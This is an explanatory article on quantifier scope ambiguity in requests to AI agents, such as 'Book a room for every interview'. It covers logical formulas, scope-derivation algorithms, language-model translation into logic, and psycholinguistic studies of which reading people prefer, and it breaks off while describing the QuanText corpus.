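# Quantifier scope ambiguity in instructions to AI agents: when a request may mean one, some or all

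## What "one", "some" and "all" can mean in a request

Quantifier scope ambiguity arises when a sentence contains two or more words such as "every", "a" or "not" and the grammar does not determine the order in which to apply them. Linguists and philosophers have studied it mainly in statements. It also occurs in requests to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to book, send, edit or delete things for a user. In these requests, the choice of meaning determines what the agent does.

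A user who says "Book a room for every interview" may want one room that all the interviews share, or a separate room for each. A user who says "Don't delete all the logs" (the files in which software records its activity) may want the agent to keep some of the logs, or all of them.

A quantifier is a word or phrase that gives the number or share of things, such as "every", "some", "no" or "three". An indefinite is a noun phrase, such as "a room" or "some files", that does not identify which one the speaker means. An operator is any word whose meaning applies to part of a sentence, which includes quantifiers as well as words like "not", "usually" and "must". An operator's scope is the part of the sentence's meaning to which it applies, and a reading is one of the meanings that an ambiguous sentence allows. In a surface-scope reading, the operators apply in the order they appear in the sentence.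 In an inverse-scope reading, a later operator applies over an earlier one. É. Kiss and Pafel (2017), in *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, explain the difference in terms of dependence. If "every woman" has the wider scope in "Some man danced with every woman", the man may change from woman to woman.

Many ambiguous sentences confuse nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds". The grammar allows this to mean that the same person is in every accident, but nobody understands it that way. Likewise, a user who types "Send me a summary every morning" does not expect the same summary each day.

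### The two requests in logic

Logicians write "for every x" as ∀x and "there is at least one y" as ∃y, where x and y are placeholders for things. The arrow → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "it is not the case that". With Books(y, x) for "the agent books y for x", the room request comes out as follows:

- One shared room: ∃y (Room(y) ∧ ∀x (Interview(x) → Books(y, x)))
- A room for each: ∀x (Interview(x) → ∃y (Room(y) ∧ Books(y, x)))

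In words, the shared-room formula is "there is a room such that, for every interview, the agent books that room for it", and the room-for-each formula is "for every interview, there is a room that the agent books for it". The formulas contain the same symbols and differ only in nesting. With ∃y outside ∀x, the agent must use one room for all the interviews, whereas with ∃y inside, it can choose a room separately for each. *FOLBench* (2026), which grades language models' answers by turning them into logical formulas, scores quantifier structure separately because an inversion like this changes the meaning radically but leaves most of the text unchanged.

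Because "a room" comes before "every interview", the shared room is the surface-scope reading and a room for each interview is the inverse-scope reading. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) gives the same pair of formulas for "Every agent can prevent a breach". In that sentence "every" comes first, so on the surface-scope reading each agent may prevent a different breach. "Surface" and "inverse" describe how a reading relates to word order, so either term can apply to either meaning.

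The log request has a quantifier and a negation:

- Keep some: ¬∀x (Log(x) → Deletes(x))
- Delete none: ∀x (Log(x) → ¬Deletes(x))

Here "not" comes first, so keeping some is surface scope and deleting none is inverse scope. Whether English allows the delete-none reading depends on small choices of wording. Filippo Beghelli and Tim Stowell, in their chapter of Szabolcsi's *Ways of Scope Taking* (1997), judge "John didn't read all the books" to be ambiguous in this way, but "John didn't read every book" to mean only that he left at least one unread. If they are right, "Don't delete every log" has no delete-none reading. Their evidence is their own judgment of sentences spoken with neutral intonation, and they note that stress, which a typed request lacks, changes how some of their examples can be read.

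"Don't delete all the logs" can mean that none should be deleted, but that may be the less common reading. In an experiment in *Children's Acquisition of Homogeneity in Plural Definite Descriptions*, French-speaking adults mostly took a negated sentence with "tous" ("all") to mean "not all". Users who want every log kept can say "Don't delete the logs", which is plainer. It works like "Frank didn't open his presents", an example discussed in *Putting plural definites into context*, which means that he opened none of them.

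In both requests one reading entails the other. If a single room serves every interview, then every interview has a room. If the agent deletes no logs, then it has not deleted all of them, provided there was at least one. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* gives the example "All T-shirts are not dried", which is true on both readings when no shirt is dry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Pietroski and Norbert Hornstein ask whether such sentences are ambiguous at all. "Every man loves a woman" might have just the general meaning, with one woman loved by all as a special case that people mistake for a second meaning. Whether or not they are right about the grammar, an agent that follows only the general meaning could book three rooms when the user wants one shared room.

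Other pairs of readings are independent, so either can be true while the other is false. LibreTexts' *Scope ambiguities*, a textbook section by Paul Kroeger, gives the example of a library with 10,000 books, 600 of them valuable. After a fire, the librarian finds 300 of the valuable ones. "I did not find many valuable books" is then true if it means that there are many valuable books the librarian did not find, and false if it means that the librarian found few. If the library had only five valuable books and all of them were lost, the first reading would be false and the second true.

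### Other ways a request leaves the number open

Scope ambiguity needs two operators. A request can leave the number of items or actions open with fewer.

"Email the applicants" could mean sending one message to the whole group or a separate message to each person. A single message with everyone's address on it would show every applicant who else had applied. Sending one message is the collective reading, in which something happens once for the group as a whole. Sending separate messages is the distributive reading, in which it happens separately for each member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with "The politicians lifted the piano", which may describe one joint lift or a separate lift by each politician.

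AI researchers often conflate the distinction between collective and distributive readings with scope. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) draws on Ambrosia, a dataset in which Saparina and Lapata define scope ambiguity through the question "What activities does each gym offer?" Its "collective" answer is the activities common to all the gyms, and its "distributive" answer is a list for each gym. Aruta and colleagues also describe their scope examples as distributive or collective, and their answer key contains a formula for each reading when a sentence has both. But in Ambrosia's "collective" answer, the activity has wider scope than "each gym", as the shared room has wider scope than "every interview", and the gyms do nothing as a group. An agent might also book the same room for every interview in separate transactions, which is shared in scope but distributive in execution.

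An indefinite may stand for a particular thing or for any thing of the kind. LibreTexts gives the example "Susan wants to marry a cowboy", which is true if Susan has chosen a man who happens to be a cowboy, and also if she has met nobody yet but wants her husband to be a cowboy. A user who writes "If a server goes down, stop the release" may mean any server, or may be thinking of the one that has been failing all week. Janet Fodor and Ivan Sag argued in 1982 that an indefinite used for a particular thing refers directly to that thing and is not a quantifier. According to É. Kiss and Pafel, part of Fodor and Sag's case rests on sentences like one in which the speaker would have inherited money "if a friend of mine from Texas had died in the fire". The speaker can have one friend in mind even though the phrase is inside an if-clause, and ordinary quantifiers do not take scope outside an if-clause.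 The shared-room reading is ambiguous in the same way, since the user may accept any one room or may mean the boardroom without having said so.

In logic, "some" (∃) means at least one. By that definition, an agent that sends a survey to a single customer has complied with "Send the survey to some customers". But Amiraz, in *Not all scalar inferences are alike*, notes that speakers find "some" unnatural for a single item, and that "I was surprised that some of you passed" strongly implies more than one pass. The user presumably wants the survey sent to several customers, but the agent can't tell from the request how many.

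Every quantifier also ranges over a domain, the set of things it counts, and users seldom state it. "Archive all the invoices" might cover the open folder, this year's accounts or every invoice the company holds. The choice of words can help narrow the domain. Beghelli and Stowell accept "They examined all the shells carefully" after a sentence about shells that two girls found on a beach, but they find "They examined all shells carefully" odd there, since "all shells" concerns shells in general. "Each" needs a set that the conversation has already supplied, whereas "every" works with or without one. "Archive each invoice" therefore suggests a known list more strongly than "Archive every invoice" does.

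Finally, an instruction about one item may be meant for all items like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "John ate breakfast with a gold fork", which can describe one breakfast or a habit. Similarly, a user who watches an agent save a report and types "Put the date in the file name" may mean that file only or every file from then on. Model developers have published guidance on how far to generalise in such cases. It can also be unclear what counts as the same item. "I paid for the same car" can be a complaint about paying twice for one vehicle, or a remark that the speaker now owns the same model as someone else. "Delete this photo" can mean one copy, or every copy including the backup.

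### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

People call almost any unclear request "ambiguous", but different kinds of unclearness need different treatment. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* defines ambiguity as uncertainty about how one level of representation maps onto another, such as a string of words onto a logical form, and vagueness as uncertainty about what a particular term means. Borderline cases are the usual sign of vagueness. "Delete the old logs" is vague because some logs are neither clearly old nor clearly not, and the agent needs a cut-off date to resolve this, not a list of possible readings.

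A request is underspecified when it lacks information that the task needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says he is going to visit "one of my sisters". His meaning is clear, but he doesn't say which sister. Similarly, "Book a room for Tuesday's interview" doesn't say which room to book when five are free. An agent may often fill such a gap as it likes, but not always. "I ordered filet mignon" doesn't specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw, but a customer expects it cooked at a restaurant and raw at a butcher's.

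Philosophers have tests for telling ambiguity from missing detail. One test is whether a sentence that seems to contradict itself can be true. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true because "bank" has two meanings, but "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot, because "aunt" has one meaning that doesn't specify the side of the family. Another test uses ellipsis, the omission of repeated words. In "I'm happy that every man met two women and Jim is too", "every man" cannot take wide scope in one half and narrow scope in the other, which suggests that the scope readings are separate meanings. This test works less well when one reading entails the other. "Maya booked a room for every interview, and Tom did too" is true if Maya booked a single shared room and Tom booked three, because the reading on which every interview has a room covers both cases.

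Research on AI systems uses these terms differently. *Beyond Single Models* (2025), which tests whether language models can detect unclear instructions about moving blocks, classifies vague quantities as "numerical ambiguity". Ambrosia's "vagueness" category includes a question about a job's "required experience", asked of a database with one column for minimum years and another for preferred years. The difficulty there is knowing which column the user wants, not deciding a borderline case. A model's score on "ambiguity" may therefore be a poor measure of how well it handles scope.

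### What an instruction adds to a statement

A statement is true or false, and semanticists tell its readings apart by asking in which situations each would be true. Instructions do not fit that method directly. As Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, puts it, imperatives cannot be true or false, but an agent can satisfy them: "kiss me and hug me" is satisfied exactly when the hearer does both. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, likewise takes the content of an imperative to be its realization conditions, the conditions under which the addressee has carried it out. The formulas above carry over with this change. Each one now sorts the possible outcomes into those that comply with the request and those that do not. With three interviews and ten logs, the sorting looks like this:

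| Request | What the agent does | Surface scope | Inverse scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a room for every interview | Books one room for all three | Complies | Complies |
| | Books three different rooms | Fails | Complies |
| | Books a room for one interview only | Fails | Fails |
| Don't delete all the logs | Deletes none | Complies | Complies |
| | Deletes four | Complies | Fails |
| | Deletes all ten | Fails | Fails |

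A wrong reading leads to one of two errors. Over-application is acting on more items than the user meant, such as deleting four logs when the user wanted all ten kept, or booking three rooms when the user wanted one. Under-application is acting on fewer, such as keeping all ten logs when the user wanted most of them deleted.

An agent cannot always play safe by choosing the outcome in the table that complies on both readings. If the three interviews take place at the same hour, one room satisfies both formulas but is useless to the user, because the timetable requires different rooms and the room-for-each formula does not. The same approach can fail for the logs, because "Don't delete all the logs" usually comes with another task, such as "Free up 20 gigabytes, but don't delete all the logs". An agent that deletes nothing complies with the part about the logs on either reading but does not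 free any space.

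## Listing the readings a request allows

Before an agent can judge what a user meant by "Book a room for every interview", it needs a list of the possible meanings. Linguists and computer scientists have developed several procedures, mainly for statements, that derive such a list from a sentence's grammar. These procedures also work for requests because they depend only on how the operators combine.

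### Deriving two readings from one sentence

Robert May proposed in 1977 that grammar produces scope readings by silently moving phrases to the front of the sentence. He called the operation quantifier raising. For the room request it works like this:

1. Move "every interview" to the front and leave a variable, x, in its place: [every interview x [book a room for x]].
2. Move "a room" to the front of the result and leave y in its place: [a room y [every interview x [book y for x]]].

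A moved phrase has scope over everything in the brackets that follow it, so this structure means one shared room. If "a room" moves first and "every interview" second, "every interview" is outermost, and the structure means a room for each interview. English speakers never pronounce the moved version. É. Kiss and Pafel describe Hungarian as a language where quantifiers move to the front of the predicate in the spoken sentence, and a sentence with two of them has only the reading that matches their spoken order. Some linguists take this as evidence that English has the same movement in hidden form, while others think it shows that grammar needs no hidden level.

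Robin Cooper's method, Cooper storage, gives the same two readings without moving anything. A program builds the meaning of the request from its parts:

1. When it reaches "a room", it puts the quantifier into a store with the variable y, and uses only y in the sentence.
2. It does the same with "every interview" and x. The sentence is now just "book y for x", and the store holds two quantifiers.
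3. It takes the quantifiers out one at a time and wraps each around what it has built so far.

The quantifier retrieved from the store last has the widest scope. The interviews all share one room if "a room" is retrieved last, but each can have its own if "every interview" is retrieved last.

### Why some orders are impossible

A sentence with n quantifiers has at most n! scope orders, because any of the n can be outermost, any of the remaining n − 1 can come next, and so on. That gives at most two orders for two quantifiers, six for three and 120 for five.

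Not every order of the quantifiers gives a possible reading. Hobbs and Shieber show in *An Algorithm for Generating Quantifier Scopings* that "Every representative of a company saw most samples" has five readings, although its three quantifiers can be ordered in six ways. "Send every translation of a report to two reviewers" has the same structure, and its impossible order is "every translation", then "two reviewers", then "a report". In that order, the agent would settle on a report only after going through the translations and considering two reviewers for each. But "of a report" helps determine which translations count, so the agent needs it before it can go through them.

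In Cooper storage, this order produces a broken formula. "A report" comes out of the store first and wraps around "send t to v" (t for the translation, v for the reviewer), where it binds nothing because no report is mentioned. "Every translation of r" comes out last, which leaves its variable r outside the scope of "a report". Hobbs and Shieber point out this flaw in the standard version of Cooper's method. May's theory blocks the order with a separate condition that every variable must fall within the scope of its quantifier.

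Hobbs and Shieber's own algorithm never generates the broken formula. It represents each quantified phrase as a bundle of a quantifier, a variable and a restriction, which is the description of the things the quantifier ranges over. The request starts out as:

send(⟨every t: translation(t) ∧ of(t, ⟨a r: report(r)⟩)⟩, ⟨two v: reviewer(v)⟩)

To apply a bundle, the program replaces it with its variable and wraps its quantifier around the whole formula. It cannot apply a bundle that is still inside another one, so it cannot start with "a report". When it applies "every translation", it can settle "a report" inside the restriction, which then means "translation of any report", or it can leave "a report" for later. The possibilities are:

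- Apply "every translation" first and settle "a report" inside it. Only "two reviewers" remains, and it goes on the outside. This gives one reading.
- Apply "every translation" first and leave "a report" for later. The program can then apply "a report" and "two reviewers" in either order, which gives two readings.
- Apply "two reviewers" first and "every translation" next. "A report" either stays inside the restriction or goes on the outside, which gives two more.

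| Order, widest scope first | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| every, a, two | Sends each translation of any report to two reviewers, who may differ from one translation to the next |
| two, every, a | Sends the translations of all the reports to the same two reviewers |
| a, every, two | Picks one report and sends each of its translations to two reviewers, who may differ |
| a, two, every | Picks one report and sends all its translations to the same two reviewers |
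| two, a, every | Picks two reviewers and sends each of them all the translations of one report, possibly a different report for each |

The algorithm rules out a larger share of the possible quantifier orders as sentences get longer. "Some representative of every department in most companies saw a few samples" has 14 readings out of 24 orders, and adding "of each product" after "samples" gives 42 out of 120. The algorithm also handles "not". In "Don't delete all the logs", it can place "all the logs" inside the negation, so that the agent keeps some logs, or outside it, so that the agent deletes none.

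The algorithm can still list too many readings, because it uses only the sentence's structure and ignores the choice of words. For "Don't delete every log", it would include the reading that no logs should be deleted, which Beghelli and Stowell's judgments rule out. É. Kiss and Pafel report a similar restriction for "All senators on a key congressional committee voted for the amendment", which can only be about one particular committee. With "every senator" instead, the sentence can also be about senators on any such committee.

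### Indefinites that escape their clause

Quantifier raising normally stops at the edge of a clause. "If every server goes down, stop the release" therefore means the agent should stop the release when all the servers are down. It cannot mean that, for every server, the agent should stop the release if that server goes down. That reading would stop the release at the first failure.

Indefinites can escape, as "a server" does when "If a server goes down, stop the release" is about one particular server. Because Fodor and Sag treat such an indefinite as a direct reference to a thing, their account always gives it the widest scope in the whole sentence. Donka Farkas found counterexamples in 1981, in which an indefinite escapes its clause but stays within the scope of another quantifier. A request can have the same structure: "Have each team close every ticket that mentions a bug in the payment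 system." It has at least three readings:

- Each team closes all tickets that mention any such bug.
- Each team has its own bug, and closes all the tickets that mention that one.
- There is one bug, and every team closes the tickets that mention it.

Fodor and Sag's account leaves out the reading with a bug for each team. According to É. Kiss and Pafel, Angelika Kratzer argued that such readings need a pairing that is already clear from the context. Here, a list that assigns a bug to each team could provide it.

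Tanya Reinhart's widely adopted account from 1997 uses choice functions. A choice function f takes a set and returns one of its members, so f(Bug) is one of the payment system's bugs. The phrase "a bug" then stays inside its clause, and only the choice of f happens further out. With one bug per team, the request becomes:

∀t (Team(t) → ∃f ∀k ((Ticket(k) ∧ Mentions(k, f(Bug))) → Closes(t, k)))

Moving ∃f to the front gives the reading with one bug for all the teams. If we instead moved only "there is a thing y" to the front and left "y is a bug" in the description of the tickets, any object that is not a bug, such as an office chair, would satisfy the formula. No ticket mentions a bug that is identical to the chair, so each team could comply by closing nothing. A choice function avoids this because f(Bug) is always a bug.

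### Representing the readings without listing them

May revised his theory in 1985 so that the quantifiers in a single structure could apply in either order. Computational linguists went further and built what they call underspecified representations, which leave scope open until a later step needs it resolved. Such a representation compactly describes several definite readings, so it differs from an underspecified request, which lacks information.

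Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal Recursion Semantics*, present one of the best-known systems. It cuts a sentence's meaning into pieces and labels each piece with a handle. Kallmeyer (2011) illustrates the method with "every dog chases some white cat". In slightly simplified form, the room request looks like this:

- h1: every(x, h2, h3)
- h2: interview(x)
- h4: a(y, h5, h6)
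- h5: room(y)
- h7: book(y, x)

Each quantifier has a slot for its restriction and a slot for the rest of its scope. The slots h3 and h6 are still empty. Putting h4 into h3 and h7 into h6 gives a room for each interview. Putting h1 into h6 and h7 into h3 gives one shared room. A program can store the five lines and fill the slots only when it has to act. It can also rule out the shared room without listing any readings, by adding a constraint such as "h4 must be inside h1".

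A full list of readings can be enormous. *Regular tree grammars as a formalism for scope underspecification* (Koller, Regneri and Thater, 2008) counts the readings that a large hand-written grammar of English assigns to 999 sentences about tourism from the Rondane treebank, a collection of grammatically analysed sentences. The median was 56 readings per sentence. Forty-nine sentences had 650,000 or more, and the most ambiguous had about 4.5 trillion. A compact representation of that sentence's readings needed only about 75,000 rules, which an ordinary computer of the time produced in 15 seconds.

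People notice far fewer readings than this grammar produces. It assigns about 65,000 to "But that would give us all day Tuesday to be there", an example from Pinkal and Koller (2005). The count is so high partly because the grammar treats names and pronouns as quantifiers. A name refers to the same thing wherever it comes in the scope order, so moving it adds to the count without adding a meaning.

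### Pruning the list

Many of the listed readings are logically equivalent. In *An Improved Redundancy Elimination Algorithm for Underspecified Representations*, Koller and Thater (2006) discuss a sentence about a bus service from Oslo to Alta through Sweden. The grammar gives it 3,960 readings, all equivalent. A sentence about putting up tents "in the lee of a small hillside" has 480 readings but only two meanings.

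Their algorithm uses rules for when two neighbouring quantifiers can swap places without changing the meaning. Two indefinites usually can, so "there is a room and there is a projector" means the same as "there is a projector and there is a room". When every reading in one part of the compact representation has an equivalent elsewhere, the program deletes that part. The median number of readings fell from 56 to 4, while the true number of distinct meanings under the same rules was 3. The 2008 paper improved the method so that it removed all redundancy for 96% of the sentences tested. Running it on the entire corpus took little more than a minute. Koller and colleagues estimated that comparing readings pair by pair would have taken several billion years for the 49 largest cases.

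Facts about the situation can rule out more readings. Hobbs and Shieber mention "I've met a child of every man in this room", where one child cannot have all the men as parents. They leave such cases to world knowledge, which their algorithm lacks. An agent can often get the relevant knowledge through its tools. If the calendar shows three interviews at the same hour and each needs a room to itself, the agent can rule out the reading in which they share one room.

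Facts can also make readings coincide. If only one report exists, the five readings of the translation request reduce to two, which differ only in whether all the translations must go to the same two reviewers. If there is only one interview, the two readings of the room request require the same thing, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them.

### When one reading entails another

Entailment between readings looks like another reason to shorten the list. "One room for all the interviews" entails "a room for each interview":

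1. Suppose that some room, call it b, is such that the agent books b for every interview.
2. Take any interview, i. The agent books b for i, and b is a room, so there is a room that the agent books for i.
3. Nothing in step 2 depended on which interview i was, so the same holds for every interview.

The converse fails when there are two or more interviews, because the agent can book a different room for each.

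"The agent deletes none of the logs" implies "the agent does not delete all of the logs" only if there is at least one log. If there are no logs, "the agent deletes every log" is true because there is no counterexample, so "not all" is false while "none" is true. "Not all" does not imply "none", because the agent may delete some logs and keep others.

The direction of entailment can reverse inside a larger sentence. "One room serves every interview" is stronger than "every interview has a room", so its negation is weaker. If it is false that every interview has a room, it is also false that one room serves them all, but the converse does not hold. Koller and Thater (2010), in *Computing Relative Normal Forms in Regular Tree Languages*, therefore make their entailment rules depend on whether the relevant part of the formula is in a positive or a negative position. They use the rules to find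 a sentence's weakest readings, those that entail no weaker reading on the list. In their test, this left an average of 4.5 readings per sentence out of about three million.

Someone learning from a statement can safely keep only its weakest readings. If one reading follows from all the others, it is true whenever the reading the speaker intended is true. Keeping only the weakest readings is not safe for requests, because the user may want a stronger one, such as one shared room. An agent can drop a reading that is equivalent to another on its list, but it should not drop a reading just because it entails another.

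### Translating requests with language models

Researchers now also use language models to translate sentences into logic. The aim is often a formal specification, a precise statement of what a system must do that software can check. Aruta and colleagues translate requirements into a logic that describes what agents can achieve by choosing a strategy. One of their examples is "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". With three rovers, their answer key contains two formulas:

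- Separately: ⟨⟨Rover₁⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazardous_area_1 ∧ ⟨⟨Rover₂⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazardous_area_2 ∧ ⟨⟨Rover₃⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazardous_area_3
- Together: ⟨⟨Rover₁, Rover₂, Rover₃⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazardous_area

The double brackets mean that the rovers inside them have a strategy that works whatever everyone else does, and G means "at all times". If "in_hazardous_area" means that at least one of the rovers is in a hazardous area, the separate reading entails the joint one. Each rover's strategy works whatever the others do, so all three can follow their strategies at once and stay out of hazardous areas. The joint reading does not entail the separate one, because one rover may need another to warn it or clear its path.

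The appendix to the same paper gives the sentence a different pair of readings. Either each rover can avoid some hazardous area, possibly a different one for each rover, or all the rovers can avoid the same one. Both readings give "a hazardous area" wider scope than "never", so a rover could drive into nine hazardous areas out of ten and still meet the requirement. An engineer would presumably want each rover to stay out of all of them, which requires "never" to have the wider scope. The formulas in the answer key can express that, but only if "in_hazardous_area_1" means that rover 1 is in any hazardous area. A translation can therefore settle a question of scope through the meaning of a variable name, where readers may overlook it.

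Aruta and colleagues instruct the models to write every admissible reading on its own line. The models still often merge the two readings into one formula or return only one of them, and the best system got only 68% of items with two readings right. The software that then checks a design against the formula rejects formulas that break the rules of the notation, but it does not catch these errors because a formula for the wrong reading still follows those rules.

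Some systems are built to return only one reading. *NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to identify the outermost quantifier or connective in a sentence, then repeats this on what remains until it has built a single formula. This works well for "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine", which has one quantifier. In "Book a room for every interview", the model fixes the scope as soon as it picks "a" or "every" as the outermost quantifier, and the user cannot tell from the finished formula that there was a choice. The system's formulas are syntactically correct 99% of the time, but that figure does not measure how often the scope is right.

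An agent that writes code makes the same choice without writing a logical formula. If the line that picks a room comes before the loop over the interviews, all the interviews share that room. If it is inside the loop, the program picks a room separately for each interview. Both programs run without errors, so the user may not find out which one the agent wrote until the bookings appear in the calendar.

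## Which reading people tend to choose

An agent that has listed the readings of "Book a room for every interview" still has to judge how likely each one is. Studies of how people understand such sentences can give it a prior probability for each reading, before it looks at the details of the case. Psychologists have asked people what ambiguous sentences mean and timed them as they read, and linguists have labelled the scope of quantifiers in collections of real text. Most of this evidence concerns statements, so it gives only a first estimate for requests.

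### Word order and grammatical role

Kurtzman and MacDonald (1988), in *Interpretation of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, had 24 students read sentences such as "Every kid climbed a tree". A second sentence followed, about either "the tree" or "the trees", and the students pressed a key to show whether it was compatible with the first. A student who accepted "The trees were full of apples" had allowed for different trees. Other items reversed the quantifiers, as in "A kid climbed every tree", and continued with "the kid" or "the kids". Some of the verbs described actions, like "climbed", and others described perception, like "saw". The students accepted the second sentence this often:

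| First sentence | Verb | Singular ("the tree", "the kid") | Plural ("the trees", "the kids") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every … a | Action | 25% | 81.3% |
| | Perception | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| A … every | Action | 87.5% | 14.5% |
| | Perception | 85.4% | 14.5% |

The students preferred to give the first quantifier the wider scope in both orders. This preference is harder to measure for "every … a" because a single tree fits both readings. A student could therefore accept "the tree" without having chosen the shared-tree reading. Few students reported noticing any ambiguity.

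Brasoveanu and Dotlačil's research survey *Processing quantification* describes a 2004 study in which Catherine Anderson had participants read "A cashier greeted every customer" and choose between two paraphrases. They picked the one with a single cashier 80% of the time.

In all these sentences the first quantifier is also the subject, so the preference could come from word order or from grammatical role. *Resolution of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (Kurtzman and MacDonald, 1993) compared three grammatical constructions and found that no single structural principle explained people's choices. Word order had little or no effect. In "Someone from every city despises it", "someone" comes first, but people prefer to understand the sentence as being about a different person from each city.

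AnderBois, Brasoveanu and Henderson, in *The Pragmatics of Quantifier Scope*, separated order from role statistically. They used logic puzzles from the Law School Admission Test, an American entrance exam. Each puzzle question has one correct answer, so the writers must have had a definite reading in mind, and they try not to rely on outside knowledge. From 358 observations, AnderBois and colleagues estimated the log-odds that a quantifier has the wider scope:

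4.60 − 6.16 × (not first) − 2.49 × (object) + u + v

"Not first" is 1 if the quantifier comes after the other one, and "object" is 1 if it is the verb's object and not its subject. The term u depends on the quantifier word itself, and v on the other quantifier word in the sentence. With u and v at zero, the formula gives these chances of wide scope:

- Subject, first: 99%
- Object, first: 89%
- Subject, not first: 17%
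- Object, not first: 2%

Both effects are statistically significant, and word order has the larger coefficient. AnderBois and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed about word order because each tested only a few closely related kinds of sentence.

Requests rarely have a quantified subject, because their subject is an unspoken "you". In "Book a room for every interview", the quantifiers are in the object and a prepositional phrase. Susanne Tunstall tested a similar structure in 1998 with "Kelly showed a photo to every critic last month". Readers took longer to read the next sentence when it began "The photos were" than when it began "The photo was", which suggests they had assumed a single photo. However, two later eye-tracking studies of similar sentences found that readers slowed down at plurals whichever quantifier came first.

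Georgette Ioup's 1975 survey of speakers of several languages instead supports the reading with a separate room for each interview. Ioup concluded that subjects take wide scope most readily, followed by prepositional phrases, indirect objects and direct objects. Here, "every interview" is in a prepositional phrase and "a room" is a direct object. Ioup asked people to rate how ambiguous sentences were. AnderBois and colleagues question this method because it mixes understanding a sentence with analysing it.

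### "Each", "every", "all" and the prepositions

Ioup also ranked quantifiers by how readily they take wide scope, from most to least: "each", "every", "all", "most", "many", "several", plural "some" and "a few". "She knows a solution to every problem" suggests a different solution for each problem, while "She knows a solution to all problems" suggests one solution for all of them. By this ranking, "Book a room for each interview" is the clearest way to ask for separate rooms, while "Book a room for all the interviews" tends to suggest one shared room.

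In the logic puzzles, the choice of words mattered at least as much as order and role. AnderBois and colleagues scored how well a model separates wide-scope from narrow-scope quantifiers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.859 using only order and role, 0.982 using only the words, and 0.996 using everything together. The researchers tested the model on the same sentences they used to fit it, so these scores probably overstate how well it would do on new ones.

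The puzzle sentence "Exactly three girls perform each dance" shows that words can outweigh position. The formula gives "each dance" a 2% chance of wide scope before accounting for the words, because it is an object and comes second. But the sentence means that every dance has its own three girls, so "each dance" does take wide scope. If u and v are each one standard deviation in favour of wide scope, the formula's estimate rises to 99%. The corpus has too few examples of "every" to show how it differs from "each".

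The choice between "a" and "one" also affects the reading. Scontras, Tsai and colleagues found in *Chinese Scope* that English speakers tend to take "one" to mean a specific individual. "Book one room for every interview" may therefore suggest a shared room more strongly than "Book a room for every interview" does.

When one quantified phrase is inside another, the preposition can affect the reading. "Every senator on a key congressional committee" can mean the senators on any such committee, but É. Kiss and Pafel report that "in" doesn't allow this, so "everybody in an Italian city" means the people of one city. Their claim rests on linguists' judgments of a few examples. "Delete every file in a temporary folder" seems to allow a reading that covers files in any temporary folder, despite "in", so an agent should not rely much on the preposition.

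### Knowledge of the situation

The largest difference between verbs in Kurtzman and MacDonald's 1988 results comes from what people know about the world. After "every … a", students accepted a singular continuation 25% of the time with action verbs and 62.5% with perception verbs. Many people can easily see the same thing but are less likely to act on it. Kurtzman and MacDonald give "Every child ate a cookie" as an extreme case, since the children can hardly all have eaten the same cookie.

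In 2001, Walid Saba and Jean-Pierre Corriveau turned this kind of knowledge into a formal model based on how many things typically take part in a relation. In "A doctor lives in every city", the surface reading requires one doctor to live in a great many cities. People usually live in one or two, so the model favors the reading with a different doctor for each city. Srinivasan and Yates showed in 2009 that a program can extract such numbers from a large body of text. On 46 hand-picked sentences, the numbers significantly improved the program's predictions of scope, especially for inverse readings.

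People do not always choose the inverse reading, even when the context supports it. Anderson put the sentence "A member of the club tested every recipe" in a story about a cookbook. In one version, the club's president had asked for a volunteer to test the recipes, and 81% of answers gave the surface reading, in which one member tested them all. In the other, members had to test the recipes they nominated, which makes several testers far more plausible, but only 53% of answers gave the inverse reading, in which different members could have tested different recipes.

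The cues conflict in "Book a room for every interview". Word order favours one shared room, while Ioup's rankings of roles and words favour separate rooms. The calendar may favour either reading, depending on whether the interviews overlap. No simple formula combines these cues. AnderBois and colleagues chose logic puzzles to keep world knowledge out, so their coefficients do not show how heavily to weigh calendar evidence against word order.

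### How readers revise their first choice

Readers sometimes have to revise their first interpretation of a sentence. In experiments by Brasoveanu and Dotlačil, people read "A caregiver comforted a child every night". By default, readers assume one caregiver and one child. If the next sentence begins "The caregivers wanted", they slow down because they now have to imagine different caregivers on different nights. After that, "the children" is easier to read than it would be if each plural added a separate difficulty.

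Brasoveanu and Dotlačil explain this by supposing that readers keep all three quantifiers in a single scope order:

1. The default order is "a caregiver", "a child", "every night".
2. The plural "caregivers" puts "every night" above "a caregiver".
3. "A caregiver" is still above "a child", so "every night" must now be above "a child" too.

An agent could draw a similar inference if a user writes "Send a reviewer a draft every Friday" and later mentions that "the reviewers" have all agreed. The plural shows that there are several reviewers and makes it more likely that the user wants different drafts sent.

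Inverse order does not seem to make a sentence harder to read by itself. "The same student saw every movie" requires "every movie" to take scope over "the same student", but readers did not slow down on such sentences. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil conclude that the extra effort comes from having to change how many people or things one has imagined. These experiments measure what readers understand, whereas an agent needs to know what the writer meant. A writer who wants three rooms has three in mind from the start and has nothing to revise, so writers may intend inverse readings more often than readers choose them. Labelled collections of text are closer to what the agent needs, provided the labels capture the writer's intention.

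### Scope in text-editing instructions

The most relevant collection for AI agents is QuanText, which consists of descriptions of text-editing tasks, many phrased as commands. Manshadi, Allen and Swift built it after trying to label newspaper text and finding it too hard (*A Corpus of Scope-disambiguated English Text*, 2011). They chose text editing because nobody can carry out an editing task without knowing the scope. The 500 core sentences come in roughly equal parts from help pages for command-line editors, online tutorials, and computer science graduate students describing their routine edits. Online workers supplied about 2,000 more by describing the change between sample inputs and outputs.

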